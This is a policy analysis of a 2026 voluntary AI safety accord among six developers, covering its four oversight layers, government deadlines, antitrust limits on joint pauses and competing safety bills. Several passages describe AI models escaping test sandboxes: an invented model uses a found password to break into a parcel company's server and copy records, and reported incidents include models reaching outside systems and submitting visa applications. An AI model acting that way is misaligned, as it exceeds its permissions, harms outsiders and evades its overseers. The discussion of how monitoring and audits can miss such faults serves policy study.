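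The accord has two pages, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It starts from the principle that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company then commits to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
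2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the signers commit to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

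The accord's promises concern how a company organizes its safety work. They don't limit how capable a model may become, and no test result obliges a company to stop. An agreement between developers has to settle seven questions, and the accord clearly settles only two of them, whom it binds and who checks.

Even the first layer's scope is unclear. Companies promise to monitor models "during training and deployment", which may or may not include internal use and safety tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The promise to prevent hacking doesn't seem to be limited to those stages, so a company would struggle to argue that such an attack falls outside the accord altogether.

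### How far one fault would travel

Suppose Elm, an invented signer, is testing a model in a sandbox. On Monday night the model exploits a wrong setting to reach the internet, then logs in to a parcel company's server with a password it found online. It copies some customer records and goes back to its task. Anthropic alone has reported four real cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

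Elm's monitoring software should detect the connection. But the software might not cover the machines used for tests, or an engineer with a hundred alarms to review might dismiss this one as false. If the first layer misses the fault in either way, the people in the other three layers will probably never hear of it.

If the engineer takes the alarm seriously, the internal team finds the wrong setting, corrects it, and can reasonably report that it has fixed the problem. But the team may not have asked why the model used a password it had no permission to use, and a model with that tendency could do the same thing when it finds another security gap. The team works for Elm, whose managers may want the test finished by Friday.

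The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but Elm decides how they are meant to operate. Suppose Elm's procedure is to review each week's connections on the following Monday. The control then worked as intended, even though the model had a week to do more damage. The auditor can tell Elm that the procedure is too slow, but has no common standard to cite. According to Business Standard, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing, so another signer's auditor might call the same delay a serious failure.

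The board committee could order Elm to stop testing until it understands what the model did, or decide that correcting the setting was enough. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release on safety grounds, but the accord doesn't call for that. A committee's independence also depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

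Even if all four layers work, the parcel company may still not know about the break-in. The Western Journal quotes most of the accord, and no quoted passage requires a signer to publish its findings, inform a victim, pay a penalty or pause. Other laws might require Elm to tell the parcel company. Elm's engineers could also describe the incident at the regular meetings on standards, but they would be admitting a failure to their competitors.

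Four layers also provide less protection than they seem to, because the later ones depend on the first. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each catch 80% of the faults that reach them. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 1% of faults escape all three. But the team and the auditor work mostly from records that the controls produce. If one fault in ten leaves no trace in those records, about 11% escape, and more careful reviewers could not get that below 10%. An auditor could avoid this problem by trying to break out of the sandbox and seeing whether anyone notices, but the signers would have to agree to that separately.

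### Who oversees it

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees FINRA, so he has experience with a government agency overseeing an industry's own regulator. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report should appear in the first half of February 2027.

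The Super Intelligence Force has already asked for more than is in the accord. In October it told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

An incident at Anthropic led to the force's first action. A State Department spokesman said a model in testing had submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. This is fairly close to the invented fault at Elm, except that the model's actions affected the government. If a model breaks into a parcel company instead, the force may depend entirely on the developer to report it.

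### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates until December 3, when members of the task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
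| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 (an aim) | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is true in one respect, since on January 1 anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. If the company can't name one, it will have missed a deadline it accepted four weeks earlier.

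Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. This could be useful if the auditor helps to improve the draft standards, but the company might also settle the auditor's tasks and fee first, then write standards that fit them. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committees may have nothing from the auditors to read at their first meeting.

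Faisal, whose article draws on Semafor's report, adds that the companies will prepare plans for cyber and biological risks by the end of the year and will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. A single channel could help the task force notice when several companies have the same problem. It also puts an industry association between the government and each developer. Nvidia and SpaceX were not among the forum's founders or the companies that joined soon after. Unless they have joined since, they would have to deal with the government through an association they don't belong to.

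It isn't clear how far each company has got. Anthropic and OpenAI have the least left to do on the third layer, because both already have outside evaluators working inside the company. They could still fall short, since none of OpenAI's four announced projects covers all its controls. Google and Meta gave METR access to their internal models in early 2026, but only for one study, not as a standing auditor. Less is known about preparations at SpaceX and Nvidia.

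Recent events at Nvidia raise a doubt about the fourth layer. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, during a scandal unrelated to AI safety, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The company reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The directors may have had other reasons to take him back, but if a president can influence a board's choice of chief executive, he can probably influence how strictly its committee enforces a voluntary pledge.

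### A step towards a law or a substitute for one

The best argument for the accord is who signed it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes any common body with authority over AI developers, and SpaceX did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing the employees' letter on pacing in July. Meta and SpaceX have now both promised to let an outsider check their safeguards. Zuckerberg called this "a significant positive step".

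They probably signed because the accord requires so little joint action. Its opening principle, that each company is responsible for its own technology, is almost exactly Meta's argument against a common regulator. No signer ever has to act because of something that happens at another company. The accord therefore barely changes the payoffs from racing in the two-company game. It could still reassure companies in the assurance game, but only if each company's audit findings reach its rivals.

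Supporters can also argue that the accord prepares companies for a law. By February, each signer should have a safety team, an auditor and a set of written standards. If Congress then moved to make audits compulsory, signers would have less reason to fight it, because they would have little extra to pay and would benefit when competitors who hadn't signed faced the same costs.

A law would have to add a good deal, starting with rules for the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues for such rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warning that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. His firm would gain from a larger market for audits, but he is right about the incentive. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million and a superficial one $300,000. Both would meet the December deadline, so a company that cares only about the deadline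 would choose the cheaper one.

Critics worry more that the accord will take the place of a law. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, but companies only partly kept their earlier voluntary pledges. On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill to require reviews. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

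The failure came from one objection rather than a vote, so it doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same morning that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. The talks had stalled before the signing, so the accord can't have caused the stall, though it may have made it easier for senators to wait.

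The elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. A law before 2029 would almost certainly need Republican support.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures than those in the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

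The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, a power with no equivalent in the accord. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, so the parcel company could seek compensation from Elm.

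Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its rules would begin in December 2028, though the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Congress could put the accord's four layers into law much sooner, since the signers should already have the people in place. That law would not require Elm to pause, or to tell the parcel company what its model had done.

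## Competition law and the means of making an agreement binding

The White House accord does not require any company to act in response to events at another. A joint pause would require this, and it might be illegal in the United States. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break competition law, so a developer that broke a pause agreement could argue that the agreement was unlawful from the start. The companies therefore have to resolve this legal problem before they can rely on a contract.

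### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement, so it doesn't break this law. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by giving good reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se too.

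A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output. If three developers that each planned to release a model in March agree to wait until September, their customers wait six more months for the new models. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but would also be evidence of an illegal agreement between the companies.

He quotes the Supreme Court's statement of the per se rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The Court didn't apply the rule in that case, because college football teams can't hold a season without agreeing on some rules. It weighed the effects of the limits on televised games and still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it harder to avoid the per se rule, since each can build a model without the others.

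A court that weighed the effects of a pause might also refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on price bidding among members by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court called this defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a court considers whether an agreement helps or harms competition, so a defendant can't justify one by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

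Developers could partly avoid this problem by treating safety as a quality that customers pay for. A shared test of how often models ignore instructions would help businesses compare products, so a court could count it as a benefit to competition. A pause to stop a model from escaping its developer's control would mostly protect people who aren't customers, so it is much harder to defend this way.

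On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to companies slowing down individually, but claim that the executives' public replies to Amodei were part of an illegal agreement that hurt consumers.

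The plaintiffs' case that an agreement existed looks weak. Four executives can endorse an idea on the same day without promising each other anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement rather than similar behavior. A judge has refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026), but that ruling is procedural. A signed agreement to pause would give future plaintiffs the evidence that the current plaintiffs seem to lack.

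Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If a six-month pause cost 30 million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $360 million and the damages almost $1.1 billion. Any one of the companies that agreed to the pause could have to pay the full amount. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause even if they think a court would probably uphold it.

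### Five terms graded by risk

Some terms of an agreement are legally much safer than others. The grades below are rough, because American courts have little experience with agreements like these.

| Term | Legal risk | Main concern | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Reports reveal prices, costs or release plans | Share only technical details |
| Common tests | Fairly low | The test excludes a rival, or members agree not to exceed it | Draft the test openly and let members do more |
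| Common auditor | Moderate | The auditor passes on secrets or orders several companies to pause | Give each company only its own results |
| Joint release condition | High | Customers wait longer for new products | Let each company release as soon as it passes |
| Joint training cap | Very high | Companies directly limit what they develop | Get a law or an exemption first |

A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission is the best guide to how antitrust law would treat the sharing of incident reports. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies thought properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns. A report that an agent had escaped through a network error would fit that description. Adding that the model was due for release in January would give competitors commercial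 information they don't need to fix the error.

The competition-law risk of using a common auditor depends on the auditor's powers. Felstead notes that even if each company signs a separate contract with the auditor, one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The risk is lower if the auditor only reports whether each company meets a standard. Such reports would be enough in the assurance game, where companies mainly need reassurance.

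A release condition leaves more room for competition than a training cap. Developers can still compete to pass the safety test first, whereas no amount of safety work lets a company exceed a fixed cap. OpenAI's proposed capability limit would rise as safety improves, so its legal risk would probably lie between those of the other two.

In a 2021 paper on AI and antitrust, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined several forms of cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. They argue that companies can reduce the conflict with competition law by designing their cooperation carefully. One of their examples, OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, would be a difficult case because one leading competitor would leave the race and give its resources to another.

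### Two cases about car exhaust

In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a non-price agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. From 2009 to 2014, the three companies had discussed systems that inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. They could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they assured each other that none would compete by doing so. They also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, among other things. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the agreement.

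The carmakers kept their products dirtier than necessary. A safety agreement between AI developers can go wrong in the same way, even though they would be trying to make their products safer. If several developers agree that monitoring 90% of their agents' work is enough, and each understands that nobody will offer customers more, they have agreed to limit safety. To avoid this, the agreement should state that members are free to exceed the standard. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardizing the opening through which drivers add AdBlue.

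The American case involved companies that agreed to do more than the law required. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California to keep reducing emissions while the Trump administration was weakening the federal standards. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether the four had illegally agreed among themselves. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, an official in the department's antitrust division, later told Congress that political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump criticized the deal on Twitter. The department disputed his account.

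In August 2020, the carmakers signed separate binding agreements with California. AI developers could copy that structure, with each making its promise to a government rather than to its rivals. The inquiry into the carmakers still shows that an administration that dislikes an agreement can investigate it whether or not it is legal. Developers that slowed down against the wishes of a president who rejects AI guardrails would run the same risk.

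### Ways to get legal protection

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph allows some of them. To qualify, an agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It can include only restrictions that are indispensable to those aims, and it can't allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Companies judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions and must prove it if challenged.

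In 2000, the European Commission exempted an agreement in which companies with more than 90% of European washing machine sales would stop producing their least efficient models. It reasoned that buyers would save electricity and pollution would fall, and the companies could still compete on everything else. A joint ban on a narrow class of dangerous models might be exempted for similar reasons, but a general pause would be harder to justify. Developers would also have to show that they couldn't get the same safety benefit alone. They could argue that competition stops any one company from slowing down, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses are evidence against this.

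American law gives standards bodies limited antitrust protection. Under a 2004 statute, courts judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages, not triple. But the statute doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it requires an open process with a balance of interests. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if its three founders wrote the standards alone.

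A state can also shield competitors from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy and actively supervises them. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied this protection to a North Carolina dental board that was controlled by practicing dentists and had told people without dental licenses to stop whitening teeth. California therefore could not protect a joint pause just by setting up a body for AI companies to run. State officials would have to review the body's decisions.

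Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Such letters often take months, according to Just Security. Developers couldn't wait that long after each failed test, so they would have to request a letter covering the whole scheme in advance. Even then, the letter wouldn't prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing.

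General guidance would be quicker to use, but there is little of it. In December 2024, the two federal agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for public comments on new guidelines on February 23, 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does harm mostly by preventing collaborations. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because companies rarely announce projects that their lawyers have stopped.

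### A bill to allow joint pauses

Amodei wants the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's current talks with Anthropic and Google don't need one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Both could be right, since those talks seem to concern safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown.

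Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an antitrust exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce certain risks, including weapons development, loss of human control, and AI systems that dangerously improve themselves. Companies would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for permission. The bill's text goes much further than Bloomberg's account, relayed by Asianet Newsable, which describes the bill as a way for companies to share information about threats.

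To qualify for the exemption, the companies must prove that all but an insubstantial part of their purpose was to reduce these risks. If three developers delayed their models by 60 days after a failed test, and emails revealed that one of them also wanted time to finish a competing product, a plaintiff could argue that the delay was partly commercial. Because the exemption is a defense, the companies might have to go through an expensive lawsuit to benefit from it. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause that would probably increase the overall risk, perhaps by giving a careless developer the lead.

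The bill would keep the companies' notices secret. That protects details of dangerous capabilities, but the public might not learn that the industry had agreed to stop something, or why. A better rule would require publishing the length and scope of each pause and withhold only the technical details.

Gold (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier that year. A provision in a draft bill doesn't protect companies until Congress passes the bill.

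Antitrust officials are skeptical of an exemption for AI developers. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet any frontier lab that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also sees no need for an exemption. Their reassurance is convincing when it comes to sharing information about threats, but Mondaq notes that agreements on the pace of development raise harder questions.

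Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that weighing safety against harm to competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and encourage companies to offer many other social justifications. If that reading is correct, antitrust agencies could promise not to sue over a pause, but only Congress or the Supreme Court could protect it from private lawsuits.

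### What makes a promise binding

Even a lawful promise needs a consequence that the company in breach can't waive.

| Means | What a breach costs | Who can waive it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | Losses the other parties can prove | The other parties | Losses from a secret training run are hard to prove |
| Forfeited deposit | Money paid in advance | The other parties | The deposit has to be very large |
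| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | The other members | Members may not need those benefits |
| Clause in a corporate charter | A lawsuit or a veto | Whoever can amend the charter | Few people can enforce it |
| Settlement with a regulator | Fines or a court order | The regulator | The regulator needs some power over the company |
| Statute | Penalties or a court order | The legislature | Passing one is slow, and its reach is limited |

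A contract could set the damages in advance so that nobody has to prove a loss. But American courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not if its purpose is to punish. They might therefore refuse to enforce the revenue-based penalties that Alaga and Schuett propose. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court allowed sums that protect a legitimate interest and aren't out of all proportion to it. Developers might therefore prefer to write the contract under English law.

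With a deposit, a trustee already holds the money and can pay it out when the auditor confirms a breach. Suppose a company could gain $4 billion by training in secret for two months, and the auditor catches 60% of cheats. To deter this, the deposit would have to be more than about $6.7 billion. If the company's cost of capital is 5% a year, tying up that much would cost about $333 million annually. The largest developers could afford this, but the rule against penalties might apply to deposits too.

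Expulsion works for FINRA because brokers need to be members. It also creates a new antitrust problem because competitors are acting together to exclude another company. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that expelling a store from a group that bought office supplies wasn't automatically illegal, partly because the store might not need the group to compete. If customers refused to buy from developers outside an AI standards body, expulsion would be a much stronger threat, but it would also be much easier to challenge. The body would need clear rules and a fair hearing for any member it sought to expel.

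OpenAI's 2018 charter is a statement of principles. A developer could instead put a duty to pause in its legal charter, the document that sets up the company, and give an independent trustee a special share with a veto over changes. The developer then couldn't drop the duty unilaterally, the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The antitrust risk is low if each company does this on its own, but higher if rivals negotiate matching clauses, because they have then made an agreement.

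Settlements have already bound some companies. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its change of corporate structure. As part of the terms, it promised the two states that its safety committee would keep its power to hold back a release. A company that breaks a settlement can face a large penalty. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC privacy order. A regulator could make similar settlements with each AI developer separately, but only if it already has some power over the company. The attorneys general had that power because a charity controlled OpenAI, which isn't true of Google or Meta.

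As Felstead notes, a statute requiring developers to stop at a given capability threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers who stopped would be complying with the law, not conspiring.

### Audit duties already in law

California's SB 53 includes a weak form of audit duty. Large frontier developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, within 15 days according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The law doesn't require an audit, so a company can comply by publicly explaining that it relies very little on outsiders.

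Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which legally requires outside audits. Under this kind of law, a company can't drop the third layer of the White House accord when it becomes inconvenient. But a company can still continue training after a bad audit unless the law attaches a consequence to the auditor's findings.

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

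A European Commission order to withdraw a model comes close to a binding pause on release, and the developer can't waive it. But the developer could keep using the model internally in the United States to build the next one, and the Commission's leverage is limited to what the developer would lose in Europe.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, accused it of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The magazine Reason argues that Anthropic would face less competition if its CEO, Dario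 Amodei, got the regulation he wants.

The charge is economically sound. If complying with a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $50 million spends 10%. Companies can also use safety standards as a pretext for excluding a rival. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring and its allies had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic pipes out of an electrical code, claiming that plastic was unsafe. The Court held that the company could be liable under antitrust law.

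Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A typical startup would be exempt until it became a serious challenger.

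How much a rule protects incumbents also depends on what it limits. A pause that applies only to the most capable models would do little to protect incumbents, because it restrains the leaders first and lets companies below the threshold catch up. Accreditation and licensing are more likely to protect them, because a company that already has approval benefits when newcomers have to wait for theirs. A permanent training cap could also protect the leader by preventing others from overtaking it.

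The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, is mostly about a different kind of protection. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

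The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. It could therefore replace the audit duty in Illinois. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

Anthropic calls the draft a translation of its June proposals, but the draft is weaker in at least one important way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei listed four dangers that could justify blocking a model. The draft's grounds for a block leave out the fourth, automated research that speeds up the other three, though he later gave this danger as one of his two main reasons for pacing.

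thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accuses Anthropic's policy team of protecting the company at the expense of safety. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticizes the high bar for blocking a model, and reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Charlie Bullock of LawAI is kinder. He calls the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories have offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and in the government's authority to write rules.

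Bullock also gives the best argument for the limits, which is that a president could abuse emergency powers against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. But requiring a judge's approval would guard against much of that abuse. The high damage threshold adds less protection and makes it much harder to act against a dangerous model.

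Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wants and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into a bill. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as promising clearer language on the role of states, including on standards for evaluators and whether a laboratory can shut down a model. thezvi answers that a company's opening request shows what it is willing to settle for. That is a fair point, because negotiations with Congress would more likely weaken the bill than strengthen it.

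The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, so under the draft the government could have blocked OpenAI's models only if it persuaded a judge that they were about to do something far worse.
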